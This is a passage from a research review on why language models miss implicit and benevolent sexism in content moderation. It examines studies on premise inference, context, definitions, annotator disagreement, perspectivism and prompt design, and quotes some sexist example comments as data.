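*Mario at EXIST 2025* (2025) notes that rewording the question can also change a model's answers, but that cannot explain why a model would miss sexism in friendly comments in particular.

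### Failure to supply the premise

If models miss sexism because they don't work out the unstated premise, asking them to state it first should help. *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed* (Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2024) tried this with two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on 1,120 Italian Facebook comments and 2,409 English messages, all implicitly misogynistic.

Some of the prompts drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a "warrant" is the assumption that connects a reason to a claim. In the flower example, the warrant is that women can't look after themselves. The table shows the percentage of texts that each model labelled misogynistic when it answered directly and when it first had to write out the claim and warrant.

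| Prompt | Llama 3, Italian | Llama 3, English | Mistral, Italian | Mistral, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 59% | 61% | 5% | 32% |
| Warrant first | 56% | 45% | 35% | 37% |
| Direct answer, with examples | 74% | 72% | 26% | 42% |
| Warrant first, with examples | 73% | 59% | 56% | 60% |

The warrant prompts raised Mistral's recall in every comparison and never raised Llama 3's. However, Muti and colleagues counted a refusal, or a request for more context, as "not misogynistic". Mistral's output was often a request for more context, so the longer warrant prompts may have raised its recall mainly by making it give an answer more often.

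In English, Llama 3 often refused to answer. With another prompt, which asked for the implied assumption and included examples, its English recall was 62 per cent. Counting non-answers as correct would have raised this to 91 per cent, so about three-quarters of the apparent misses were non-answers. That prompt was also a poor test of Llama 3's reasoning, because the model usually gave its verdict without first stating the assumption.

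Llama 3's results with the warrant prompts in Italian are the easiest to interpret because the model answered every time. Writing out the warrant made little difference in that setting. This weakens the idea that the model would detect the sexism if it reasoned first, but it doesn't rule out a missing premise as the cause, because a warrant helps only if it is correct.

Muti and colleagues read 150 answers each in Italian and English, produced with the best reasoning prompt for each language. They judged the premise the model stated to be correct in about a third of the Italian cases and half of the English ones. In one English joke, a man can't decide whether his day was good or bad, because a bus hit his ex but he lost his job as a bus driver. The model found no assumptions about women in the joke.

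#### The right label for the wrong reason

A wrong premise didn't always lead to a wrong label. With the prompt that Muti and colleagues checked, Llama 3 labelled 73 per cent of the Italian comments misogynistic. If their sample was typical, Llama 3 gave more than a third of all the comments the right label but a wrong premise.

Crescenzi and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Llama 3.1. Given an English prompt and the news headline each Italian comment responded to, the model labelled 89 per cent of the comments misogynistic. But when two of the researchers scored its explanations for a sample of 100 comments, the average was only 0.59, on a scale where 2 meant that the explanation identified the implied assumption and the evidence supported it.

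A model's label, right or wrong, therefore does not prove whether the model worked out the premise.

### Missing context

Some remarks make sense only to a reader who knows the thread, the speaker and the people under discussion. One Italian comment says that Pozzi was better because she didn't sing but did the same job. Moana Pozzi was a famous porn actress, so the comment insults another woman by comparing her to Pozzi. The model inferred only that Pozzi was the better singer. Muti and colleagues sorted 100 Italian errors and 74 English errors by type, and found that failing to recognise a person mentioned in the comment caused 17 of the Italian errors and none of the English ones.

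Crescenzi and colleagues tested the effect of context by giving Llama 3.1 the same Italian comments with and without the headline. The headline raised recall from 77 to 89 per cent when the prompt was in English, and from 84 to 87 per cent when it was in Italian. The headline caused these gains, since nothing else changed, but it may not have done so by making the comments clearer. All the comments were misogynistic, so recall would also have risen if the headline had made the model more likely to label any comment misogynistic. Testing an irrelevant headline and a set of harmless comments would have separated the two effects.

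The researchers' attempts to add background knowledge suggest that this concern is real. They searched Wikipedia, slang dictionaries and two books on misogyny for relevant passages and added these to the prompt. On the Italian comments, the best results with the slang dictionary and with the books were both about 92 per cent. On the English texts, adding slang definitions lowered recall from 97 per cent to 81 per cent, and adding passages from the books lowered it to 72 per cent.

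The Italian slang result is also hard to attribute to the slang. The dictionary had relevant entries for only about 109 comments, or 10 per cent. The model labelled at least 28 more comments misogynistic than it had with the headline alone, but at its previous error rate it should have missed only about 12 to 15 of those 109. If the recall figures cover all the comments, much of the gain probably came from comments for which the search had found nothing, and a change in the prompt itself may have caused it.

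Missing context can explain why a model disagrees with annotators only if the annotators had more context than the model. The expert who collected the Italian comments did, because they could see the article or post each comment answered. People who watch a video also have more context than a model given only its text, and *MuSeD* (2025) found that text-only models did slightly worse when scored against those people's judgments. But the EDOS annotators read each comment alone, as the models did. Missing context may have made those comments harder for everyone to judge, but it can't explain why a model missed sexism that the annotators saw in the same words.

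More context doesn't always help either. Claude missed more than half of the sexist speeches in the parliamentary test, even though it could read up to ten neighbouring speeches. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), adding background information written by a language model changed a hate speech classifier's Macro-F1 from 0.72 to between 0.71 and 0.75, depending on how the researchers combined it with the post.

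### A narrow definition of sexism

A model could also infer what a remark implies but not classify that implication as sexist. It might, for instance, apply the label only to hostility or to claims about all women.

Muti and colleagues found some answers in which the model identified a text's implied assumption but still labelled the text not misogynistic. They called this "denial of misogyny". For example, one text argued that makeup gives women an unfair advantage in attractiveness. The model wrote that women are judged mainly on their appearance, which the researchers accepted as the implied assumption, but it then labelled the text not misogynistic.

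Only 7 of the 174 sorted errors were of this type, which suggests that the premise was a much more common problem than the definition. The paper also gives a percentage that would make this error far more common in English, and the two figures can't both be right. The low count fits better with the recall and the other error counts.

Other mistakes suggest that the models sometimes treated gender as irrelevant. The researchers looked at 50 texts in each language that Llama 3 labelled correctly when answering directly but incorrectly after reasoning. One Italian comment called its target an anorexic liar, using the feminine form of the word for "anorexic". Llama 3 reasoned that anorexia affects both men and women and concluded that the comment wasn't misogynistic.

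The model's reasoning was true but missed the attack on a particular woman. These cases show how reasoning can make an answer worse, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose only texts where it had. Across all the Italian comments, reasoning lowered Llama 3's recall with examples by only about one point, so it must have corrected nearly as many answers as it made wrong.

Giving the model a different definition of sexism would test whether this explanation is causal. When GPT-5.6 Terra classified Arabic comments, switching between two definitions barely changed its recall, but both definitions were fairly broad and the model was already missing little of the sexism.

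Chance and Chang ran a similar test on slurs, giving models the same posts with and without definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. The definitions raised F1 for reclaimed posts in four models, including GPT-4o, and lowered it in two. The definitions changed the models' explanations more consistently than their labels. Every important word from the definitions became common in the explanations, and some words from the definition of reclaimed use appeared even when a model had labelled the post derogatory.

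Much of the gain in one of the improved systems, Google's ShieldGemma, came from the model becoming less likely to flag posts in general. After the researchers added a sentence allowing reclaimed slurs, the average violation probability it assigned fell by 0.13 for posts with reclaimed slurs and by 0.06 for derogatory posts. Definitions can therefore affect a model's labels, but a model that repeats a definition may not be applying it.

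### Models that argue both sides

Guo and colleagues also asked their eight models to defend and criticise each comment in EDOS-implicit. The prompts used Moral Foundations Theory, which explains moral judgments by six values: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. Each model had to argue that the comment was sexist because it violated some of these values, and separately that it was not sexist because it upheld some.

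All eight models could argue both sides. Human evaluators rated at least 89 per cent of each model's arguments on either side fully comprehensible and at least 71 per cent very relevant. The researchers had chosen these models from a group of 14 for their fluent and relevant arguments, so the result doesn't show that every model can argue both sides. Anthropic's Claude-2, which they left out, declined to defend the sexist comments.

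GPT-3.5-turbo, LLaMA-2 and Zephyr mostly appealed to the values of care and equality when criticising a comment, and to proportionality, loyalty and authority when defending it. Mistral used authority for both criticism and defence, sometimes as a woman's right to make decisions about her own life and sometimes as the speaker's right to an opinion. Falcon relied heavily on care for both.

Some defences contradicted the comment. When a comment called women accessories, LLaMA-2 argued that the phrase recognised their worth as human beings.

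#### Is sexism easier to criticise than to defend?

GPT-4 rated how relevant each argument was to its comment, from 0 to 100. Criticisms scored higher than defences, which could mean that safety training had made the models better at opposing sexism. To test this explanation, Guo and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100 non-sexist comments. They also had GPT-4 rate how relevant the original arguments were to randomly chosen comments from the sexist set. The table shows the results averaged over the eight models.

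| Argument | Sexist comment | Non-sexist comment | Wrong sexist comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is sexist" | 92 | 93 | 56 |
| "This is not sexist" | 78 | 82 | 46 |

For every model except gpt-3.5-turbo, arguments that a comment was sexist scored higher than arguments that it wasn't, even when the comment was harmless. Guo and colleagues conclude that it is generally easier to explain why something is sexist than why it isn't, and that safety training may not be the cause of the difference.

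In the last column, criticisms also scored about 10 points higher when GPT-4 compared them with the wrong comment. An argument about demeaning women is somewhat relevant to almost any sexist comment, so a simpler explanation for much of the 14-point gap may be how general the criticisms were. We can't tell from the ratings which side had the better case, because they measured relevance rather than truth or persuasiveness.

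This experiment also makes it less likely that WizardLM missed sexism because it lacked vocabulary or fluency. It labelled most of the sexist comments not sexist, yet evaluators found 90 per cent of its arguments for why those comments were sexist at least somewhat helpful. But the prompt gave it the conclusion, so it could write these arguments without deciding whether they applied. It could also write relevant arguments that harmless comments were sexist.

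#### Does a model believe its defence?

A model's defence of a sexist comment is not evidence that the model would label the comment harmless. The prompt asked for a defence and, for gpt-3.5-turbo, even supplied its opening words. The same model argued the opposite when asked, and some models defended comments they had labelled sexist.

A neutral question would be better evidence, but a model's answer to it may still not match what the model does elsewhere. Jung and colleagues compared models' scores on the sexism questionnaire with the wording of reference letters the models wrote for men and women. Models with lower sexism scores tended to write more stereotyped letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low score but used many words about warmth and generosity in its letters for women.

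### What training changes

How a model judges sexism could depend on its base model, which is trained only to continue text, or on later instruction tuning. Guo and colleagues didn't test base models, but they tested two pairs of chatbots, each pair built by different teams from the same base model. The d′ and c values below are calculated from their published accuracies.

| Base model | Chatbot | Recall | False positive rate | d′ | c |
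|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | Vicuna | 69% | 43% | 0.65 | −0.16 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | WizardLM | 40% | 25% | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral | 81% | 7% | 2.35 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr | 80% | 11% | 2.08 | 0.20 |

Vicuna and WizardLM were both poor at separating sexist from harmless comments, but Vicuna leaned towards "sexist" and WizardLM towards "not sexist". Vicuna was trained on conversations that users shared, and WizardLM on instructions written by an AI. Mistral and Zephyr were both good at separating the comments and had similar thresholds for labelling them sexist.

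These pairs suggest that separation depended more on the base model than on later training, which could still change the threshold considerably. But there are only two pairs, and the prompts differed within each. Later training may also affect separation, since Meta's LLaMA-2 chatbot separated the comments much better than Vicuna or WizardLM despite coming from a smaller version of the same model family.

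Aldayel and colleagues showed the effect on the threshold more directly by training versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral only on hateful comments. Afterwards, neither model labelled any harmless text correctly on either explicit or implicit texts, so their F1 for harmless texts was zero.

Meanwhile, LLaMA-2's F1 for implicit misogyny rose only from 0.64 to 0.65, so anyone looking only at that score would have missed the damage. No developer would deliberately train a moderation system this way, but the experiment shows that training examples can change how readily a model labels a text hateful without teaching it to recognise hate.

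#### Benevolence bias

Training a model to be agreeable could also make it too charitable. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for "benevolence bias", a general tendency to give kind or socially approved answers. This bias is different from benevolent sexism.

The researchers gave models 406 survey questions and asked them to answer as people with particular backgrounds. They ordered each question's N possible answers from least to most benevolent and compared the models' answers with those of real respondents:

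bias = Σ (i / N) × (Fᵢ − Gᵢ)

Here Fᵢ is the share of the model's answers that chose option i, and Gᵢ is the share of people who chose it. If a question has four options and every answer moves one step in the benevolent direction, the bias is 0.25.

Of the six categories, benevolent interpretation is the closest to reading an ambiguous remark charitably. Li and colleagues describe 18 models but list results for 23. Across those 23, the average bias in this category was tiny, at about 0.005, or a fiftieth of a step on a four-option question. It was positive for 14 models and negative for nine.

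The evidence that training causes the overall bias is stronger. Li and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at five sizes, and the tuned version was more benevolent at four of them. But the comparison combined all six categories, so it doesn't show that training increased charitable interpretation in particular. Turning on a reasoning mode reduced the overall bias in all three models tested.

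Li and colleagues didn't ask any model whether a statement was sexist, and their results don't clearly predict how one would answer. Reading a statement charitably would make a model more likely to answer "not sexist", but the larger bias they found, towards avoiding harm, might make it more willing to flag a doubtful comment.

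## Is the model wrong, or is the label?

When a model answers "not sexist" to a comment labelled sexist, its answer may match that of one or even two of the three annotators who read the comment. This could happen often in EDOS-implicit. Guo and colleagues report that the share of contested comments, where annotators disagreed about whether the comment was sexist, ranges from 30.5 per cent for casual slurs to 72.5 per cent for backhanded compliments. Some of the subtlest comments therefore also have the least certain labels.

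### What adjudication does to the score

An expert settled every contested comment in EDOS, and the final label does not show how the annotators voted. Suppose ten comments each received two votes for "sexist" and one for "not sexist", and the expert chose "sexist" every time. A model that answers "not sexist" to all ten has a recall of zero, and a model that answers "sexist" to all ten has a recall of 100 per cent. If the score were the share of annotators who agreed with the model, the two models would get 33 and 67 per cent.

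The expert could also side with a single annotator against the other two. A model that agreed with the majority would then be marked wrong. Guo and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but their figures give a range for the annotators' own scores. A contested comment in EDOS-implicit has either one or two "sexist" votes, so if a share D of the comments is contested, the average annotator's recall against the final labels must lie between 1 − 2D/3 and 1 − D/3.

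| Subcategory | Contested | Average annotator's recall | Mistral's recall | WizardLM's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Casual gendered slurs | 30.5% | 80–90% | 80% | 55% |
| 3.2 Gender differences and stereotypes | 61.7% | 59–79% | 82% | 29% |
| 3.3 Backhanded compliments | 72.5% | 52–76% | 82% | 31% |
| 3.4 Condescending explanations or advice | 55.9% | 63–81% | 81% | 34% |
| 4.1 Supporting mistreatment of individual women | 56.1% | 63–81% | 79% | 30% |
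| 4.2 Supporting systemic discrimination | 49.7% | 67–83% | 82% | 29% |

Mistral matched the final labels on stereotypes and compliments more often than the average annotator could have. The annotators had an advantage, since their unanimous votes became the labels. A model with 90 per cent recall on compliments might therefore just agree with the experts more often than Mistral does, and would not clearly be better.

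WizardLM differs because its recall is far below the annotators' range in every subcategory. It missed about 1,280 comments, and only about 990 were contested. Counted by subcategory, at least 285 of its misses were comments that all three annotators called sexist. For LLaMA-2 the minimum is about 100, all of them slurs. For Mistral it is zero, so all of its misses could have been contested comments. The true numbers are probably higher, since models also miss some unanimous cases when they miss contested ones, as the Arabic test showed.

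*Explaining Matters* (2025) reports a more dramatic figure for EDOS. All three annotators chose different subcategories for 85.7 per cent of the condescending explanations. This figure probably rests on very few comments, because it matches 12 of the 14 in the test portion or 6 of the 7 in the development portion, but no whole number out of all 68. Annotators who disagree about the subcategory may also still agree that a comment is sexist.

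Some labels are wrong by the dataset's own rules. Kirk and colleagues judged 24 labels to be mistaken among the systems' shared errors, but they considered 9 of these to be grey areas, where more context or a slightly different reading of the guidelines could change the label. Many of these comments criticised one woman, and it was unclear whether the writer objected to what she had done or was using her to make a point about women. Annotators may have relied on their own experience of online sexism to decide.

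### Should a dataset settle disagreements or keep them?

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies one written standard, so disagreement means that somebody misapplied it or that it needs work. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, and the dataset works like a survey. Röttger and Vidgen later helped create EDOS, which uses prescriptive annotation.

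In a comparison of the approaches, 60 annotators were randomly split into three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two annotators, on the same scale as Cohen's kappa.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
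| Apply detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, so much of it must have come from people using different standards. The experiment shows that people could apply the guidelines' standard consistently, but not that the standard was right. The short definition reduced disagreement no more than asking for personal views did, and a chatbot asked only whether a passage is sexist gets even less guidance than the short definition provides.

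Guidelines seem to work less well on subtle sexism. Two EDOS annotators picked at random would have agreed on about 69 per cent of EDOS-implicit and 52 per cent of the compliments, despite their training. Comparing these figures with the 94 per cent above makes agreement in EDOS look too low, because EDOS-implicit excludes every comment that all three annotators agreed was harmless. But the guidelines clearly left a lot to individual judgement.

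The case for a written standard is mostly practical. A platform that enforces a policy needs a model that applies that policy, even if its users disagree with it. Written guidelines also let outsiders see the standard and object to it. Röttger and colleagues admit that no guidelines can cover everything, and that whoever writes them may ignore the views of marginalised people.

The opposing position is called perspectivism. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026), a study of content moderation, treats each annotation as a valid expression of one person's perspective, because people's backgrounds affect what they read as hateful. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, which collects several perspectives during annotation, from a strong version, which also requires the model's output to represent them. Under the strong version, the model's ideal output for a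 contested compliment might be that a third of readers would call it sexist.

Keeping every vote preserves minority views that a single label would erase, but it also preserves mistakes. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* points out that annotators disagree even about plain facts when they misread the instructions or stop paying attention. Three votes per comment are also too few for a survey of opinion. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative sample would take dozens or even hundreds of annotators per comment, and cite a study that collected labels from 641 people but for only 15 texts.

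Perspectivists must also decide which disagreements to accept. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) warns that researchers usually don't state which ones they accept. When pooled opinions determine what counts as hate speech, the resulting norm is hard to identify and therefore hard to challenge. Even if a dataset keeps every vote, someone must still decide whether "women are less intelligent" is a legitimate perspective on sexism or is itself sexist.

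### Is sexism a matter of opinion?

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue in *Subjective Isms?* that researchers have confused sexism with offence. Offence is a feeling, so it differs from person to person. An American is more likely than a European to take offence at the burning of an American flag. Sexism, on their account, depends on whether a statement uses a stereotype about women. Stereotypes belong to a culture rather than to one reader, and researchers can catalogue them. The statement that women need to be protected is therefore sexist even if the person who hears it takes no offence.

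If this is right, treating every annotator's view as equally valid lets people who accept a stereotype get it labelled as not sexist. Few people want to call a statement sexist when they agree with it. Cercas Curry and colleagues think some stereotypes are especially likely to escape notice because they sound positive or appeal to biology, such as the claim that evolution made women more nurturing. They recommend labelling sexism and offence separately, and using annotators with relevant experience of discrimination.

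By this argument, a statement can be sexist even when many readers don't mind it, but annotators still disagree about what is sexist. In *ConvAbuse* (2021), a dataset of abuse aimed at chatbots that Cercas Curry and Abercrombie helped to build, eight gender studies students labelled sexism. Six were women and two were non-binary, and nearly all came from the United Kingdom. Their agreement was still only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement. The EDOS annotators were all women and still disagreed on nearly half of the comments in EDOS-implicit.

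Cercas Curry and colleagues could reply that women's experiences differ, and that some annotators recognise a stereotype that others miss. A researcher would then need a way to find those annotators without already knowing the right answers. They concede that it is probably impossible to recruit people who can recognise every instance, or even to know what to look for when recruiting. They also accept that social norms are unclear in borderline cases, which is where subtle sexism falls.

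A more basic objection comes from Gul, who studied women's attraction to benevolently sexist men and told PsyPost (2018) that it is not researchers' job to say what is and isn't sexist. Gul said ordinary people take sexism to mean deliberately undermining someone. By that definition, sincerely calling women delicate flowers is not sexist, and a model that labels it not sexist is correct. A moderator can still reasonably use a broader definition, but should then give it to the model.

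### Whose judgement do models match?

If people disagree, a model's answers may fit some groups' views better than others'. *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism* (Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy, 2025) tested this on 7,958 English and Spanish tweets from EXIST 2024, a dataset that keeps every annotator's answer. Six people labelled each tweet, a woman and a man from each of three age groups (18–22, 23–45, and 46 or over).

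The researchers asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, about each tweet six times. The prompt assigned a profile, such as a 23-to-45-year-old woman, in only some of the runs. They then correlated the share of "yes" answers with the share of annotators who had said yes. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none.

| Model and assigned profile | All six annotators | Women | Men |
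|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, none | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1, gender | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1, gender, age and country | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 1.5, none | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5, gender | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5, gender, age and country | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Without a profile, both models matched women slightly better than men, by 0.02 to 0.03. Tavarez-Rodríguez and colleagues take this as a sign that women's views influence the models more, but the women may instead have agreed more with one another. Their average would then contain less noise and correlate better with almost anything. Noise probably also explains why the correlations are highest for all six annotators and lowest for the age groups (0.48 to 0.52 without a profile), which have only two annotators each.

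Telling a model to answer as a woman or a man did not make it better at predicting that group's answers. Gemini's correlations with women's and men's answers hardly changed, and Llama's fell sharply. A platform could not use these models in place of a panel of women.

The study provides less evidence about dismissal. Correlation mainly reflects whether the same tweets drew more "yes" answers from models and people, so a model's answers could correlate well with women's even if it answered "yes" much less often. The prompt also called for "yes" when a tweet described or criticised sexism, and the researchers counted refusals as "sexist", whereas a rule that treats everything except "yes" as "no" would count them as "not sexist".

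### How people and models argue about subtle sexism

In *A Matter of Perspective(s)*, Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues (2025) compared the public's reasoning with that of models and treated neither as the correct answer. They collected 101 ambiguous scenarios from online forums by searching for phrases such as "is this sexist?". Each of 104 people in the United States read five or six of them and said whether each was sexist and why. Three OpenAI models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered the same question three times per scenario. The researchers then coded each answer for its verdict and the points of view it considered.

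| Share of answers | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist | 53% | 36% | 52% | 56% | 63% |
| Not sexist | 38% | 49% | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| It depends | 6% | 11% | 32% | 22% | 26% |
| No verdict | 3% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 2% |
| Considers the effect on the victim | 15% | 26% | 84% | 82% | 95% |
| Considers the accused person's intentions | 28% | 35% | 34% | 43% | 41% |

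GPT-3 dismissed more scenarios than people did. The three later models rarely answered "not sexist", but they did not call many more scenarios sexist. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so about as often as people, and most of the difference came from more "it depends" answers. A yes-or-no test hides this because it forces the model to choose. GPT-3.5 would have called 91 per cent of the scenarios sexist if all its undecided answers had become "yes", but only 52 per cent if they had all become "no".

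People and models also gave different reasons. When people said that a scenario was not sexist, they most often considered the accused person's intention, which fits Gul's account of the everyday meaning. Some people argued that a remark could not be sexist if it was true, and GPT-3 produced the same argument. The later models' answers nearly always covered the effect on the victim. Length may explain part of this difference, because a long answer has room for more points of view than a one-line survey reply.

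The human figures are also less reliable than they look. The researchers discarded 209 of the 516 human answers as nonsensical or incomplete, which left about three per scenario. On average, 78 per cent of the answers to a scenario gave the same verdict, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-4.

### People also overlook benevolent sexism

Public opinion is an unreliable standard for labelling benevolent sexism, because psychologists have found that people often don't recognise it. In *The burden of benevolent sexism*, Barreto and Ellemers (2005) told 235 men and women that a group of people held either hostile or benevolent sexist beliefs. Participants were less likely to see the benevolent group as sexist, because they liked its members more. Barreto and Ellemers explain that likeable people don't fit the mental picture of a sexist. *Flattering to deceive* (Hopkins-Doyle, Sutton and colleagues,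 2018) examined in seven studies how warmth conceals the effects of benevolent sexism.

These participants based their judgement on how likeable the speaker was, which doesn't affect whether a claim demeans women. Their reasoning is therefore a problem under any definition of sexism based on what a statement claims about women. Someone who shares Gul's view could still object that their answers weren't mistaken, since the psychologists had decided in advance which beliefs were sexist.

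König and Heine (2023), in *Learning to detect sexism*, measured misses and false alarms in 73 adults in Germany. Participants first watched a video on subtle sexism, overt sexism or conspiracy theories. They then rated six statements that experts considered subtly sexist and six that mentioned men or women but that experts considered not sexist. Some of the sexist statements were benevolent, and others expressed less typical forms of hostile sexism, such as sexism against men.

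| Video | Sexist statements recognised | Other statements called sexist | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 66% | 30% | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Overt sexism | 74% | 43% | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Subtle sexism | 88% | 40% | 1.4 | −0.5 |

People who had watched the video on conspiracy theories missed a third of the subtle sexism. The video on subtle sexism led people to miss less of it, but also to label more non-sexist material as sexist. The d′ values, calculated here from the pooled answers, suggest that the video may also have made people better at telling the two apart, but König and Heine's own analysis did not find the group more accurate overall.

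The untrained crowdworkers in the EDOS pilot called almost everything sexist, so the public does not always under-recognise sexism. But when most people miss a type of sexism, a majority vote makes the problem worse. Suppose each person has a 40 per cent chance of recognising a certain compliment as sexist, independently of the others. A majority vote among three people would label it sexist 35 per cent of the time, among 11 people 25 per cent, and among 101 people 2 per cent. If each person had a 66 per cent chance, as in König and Heine's untrained group, panels of the same sizes would label it sexist 73, 87 and almost 100 per cent of the time.

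If the majority's label counts as correct, a model that labelled the first compliment not sexist would usually be marked correct, and one that recognised it as sexist would usually be marked as giving a false positive. Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that when a minority with experience of misogyny disagrees with a majority without it, researchers shouldn't give the two sides equal weight.

Choosing only women as annotators partly addresses this, since men endorse both hostile and benevolent sexism more than women do. But women endorse benevolent sexism too, and the gap between the sexes is typically smaller for benevolent than for hostile sexism. Barreto and Doyle cite research in which political conservatism explained more of the variation in sexist attitudes than gender did. Two all-women panels with different politics could therefore label the same compliments quite differently.

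## Can prompts, training or review reduce the misses?

Once a platform has decided what counts as sexist, it can try to get a model to apply that definition by rewriting the prompt, training the model on labelled comments, or sending doubtful comments for a second opinion. Any of these can raise recall just by lowering the model's threshold for labelling a comment sexist, so their effect on false positives matters too. Many studies, however, report only an F1 score.

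### Definitions, checklists, examples and reasoning

*RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) compared five prompts on EXIST 2023, a set of English and Spanish posts, each labelled by six annotators. It averaged the scores over eight OpenAI models, from gpt-4o to GPT-5.4.

| Prompt | What it contains | Mean Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | One line asking whether the post is sexist | 0.661 |
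| Step-by-step | A request to reason before answering | 0.675 |
| Persona | An instruction to act as a trained EXIST annotator | 0.722 |
| Definition | Five types of sexism | 0.728 |
| Checklist | Five criteria, any one of which makes a post sexist | 0.731 |

Spelling out the criteria in a checklist helped much more than asking for reasoning. But even with the checklist, gpt-4o caught only 55 per cent of the sexist posts, and it wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the posts that weren't sexist.

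Some of those misses may come from how EXIST defines "sexist" rather than from subtlety. Its label also covers posts that describe or criticise sexism. A model asked whether a woman's account of harassment "is sexist" could reasonably answer no, but that answer would count as a miss. *When in Doubt, Consult* built up its EXIST prompts in five stages and tested them with six model roles. For every role, adding a definition that included this rule produced the biggest improvement.

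Definitions have affected models differently. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), adding a definition made Llama 3 miss less hate speech but flag more harmless text, as lowering the threshold for flagging would. Giving GPT-5.6 Terra the annotators' definition reduced its over-flagging but did not end it, as Bazaid and Zubiaga found.

Wang and Song gave their four models a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek Flash still missed more hate against women than against other groups. Hy4's explanations suggest that it took "women like you" to mean one person, a mistake that a list of protected groups doesn't correct. In 22 of the 30 sentence templates it missed for women, it called the statement personal dislike or an attack on an individual, but cited protected-group status when the same sentence named another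 group. These statements were openly hateful, so a definition can fail even when the hate is explicit.

More examples don't always help either. In *Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa* (2025), GPT-5's recall was 88 per cent with five examples and 73 per cent with ten. The published precision and accuracy imply that its false positive rate rose from about 13 to 33 per cent, so it became worse at separating sexist from harmless text. There is only one result for each number of examples, so the choice of examples may have mattered more than their number.

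The sources disagree on whether step-by-step reasoning helps. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, reports that it significantly improves results on nuanced datasets. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it barely beat the basic prompt, and o3, an OpenAI model built to reason at length, averaged only 0.36 to 0.47 depending on the prompt. A program that always answers "not sexist" would score a little under 0.4. Scores that low suggest o3 gave almost everything the same answer, or that many of its replies were unusable, so they are weak evidence about reasoning.

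### Twenty versions of a prompt

In *Beyond Binary Moderation*, Dev, Sultana and Bosu (2025) tried to improve a prompt by revising it repeatedly. They used 1,440 comments from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Of these, 1,000 were neutral and 440 belonged to eleven categories of sexist or misogynistic remark, such as stereotyping, discrediting someone's skills and insulting someone's mother. Three models had to label comments as neutral or as one of the eleven categories. The researchers used the models' errors and stated reasons to revise the prompt, from version 00 to version 19.

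Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

| Version | Main change | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Brief category definitions, no examples | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.270 |
| 02–04 | Longer definitions, more examples | 0.364 | 0.361 | 0.340 |
| 05 | Guidance on tone and sarcasm | 0.330 | 0.366 | 0.325 |
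| 06–07 | Ambiguous comments count as harmful | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.256 |
| 14–16 | "Victim blaming" renamed "deflection", with new rules | 0.402 | 0.335 | 0.254 |
| 17 | Two definitions rewritten and shortened | 0.490 | 0.363 | 0.312 |
| 19 | 33 examples, rules for sarcasm and overlapping categories | 0.501 | 0.451 | 0.362 |

GPT-4o improved most after two definitions were shortened. Two of the three models did worse when guidance on tone and sarcasm, meant for subtle remarks, was added.

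A higher MCC doesn't necessarily mean fewer misses, because MCC also rises when a model moves a comment from the wrong sexist category to the right one, which doesn't affect whether a moderator sees it. Dev and colleagues give yes-or-no results only for GPT-4o with the final prompt, so it is unknown how many misses the revisions removed. With that prompt, GPT-4o flagged 337 of the 440 sexist comments (77 per cent) and 6 of the 1,000 neutral ones (0.6 per cent). The paper's false positive figure of 1.7 per cent is instead the share of flagged comments that were neutral.

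These rates give a d′ of 3.2 and a c of 0.9. GPT-4o separated the sexist comments from the neutral ones very well but was biased towards labelling them not sexist. If c were zero, it would catch about 95 per cent of the sexist comments and flag about 5 per cent of the neutral ones. The neutral comments were easy to tell apart, though, because ordinary remarks about code have little in common with sexist ones.

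More than half of the 103 misses came from three categories. GPT-4o missed 22 of the 40 remarks about physical appearance, 21 of the 40 discrediting remarks and 16 of the 40 objectifying ones. In the other eight categories, it missed about one in seven. It considered one of the discrediting remarks, "added Mean Girls", neutral. Some labels are debatable. For example, a pun about two dyslexics who walk into a bra is labeled sexist, so it counts as a miss.

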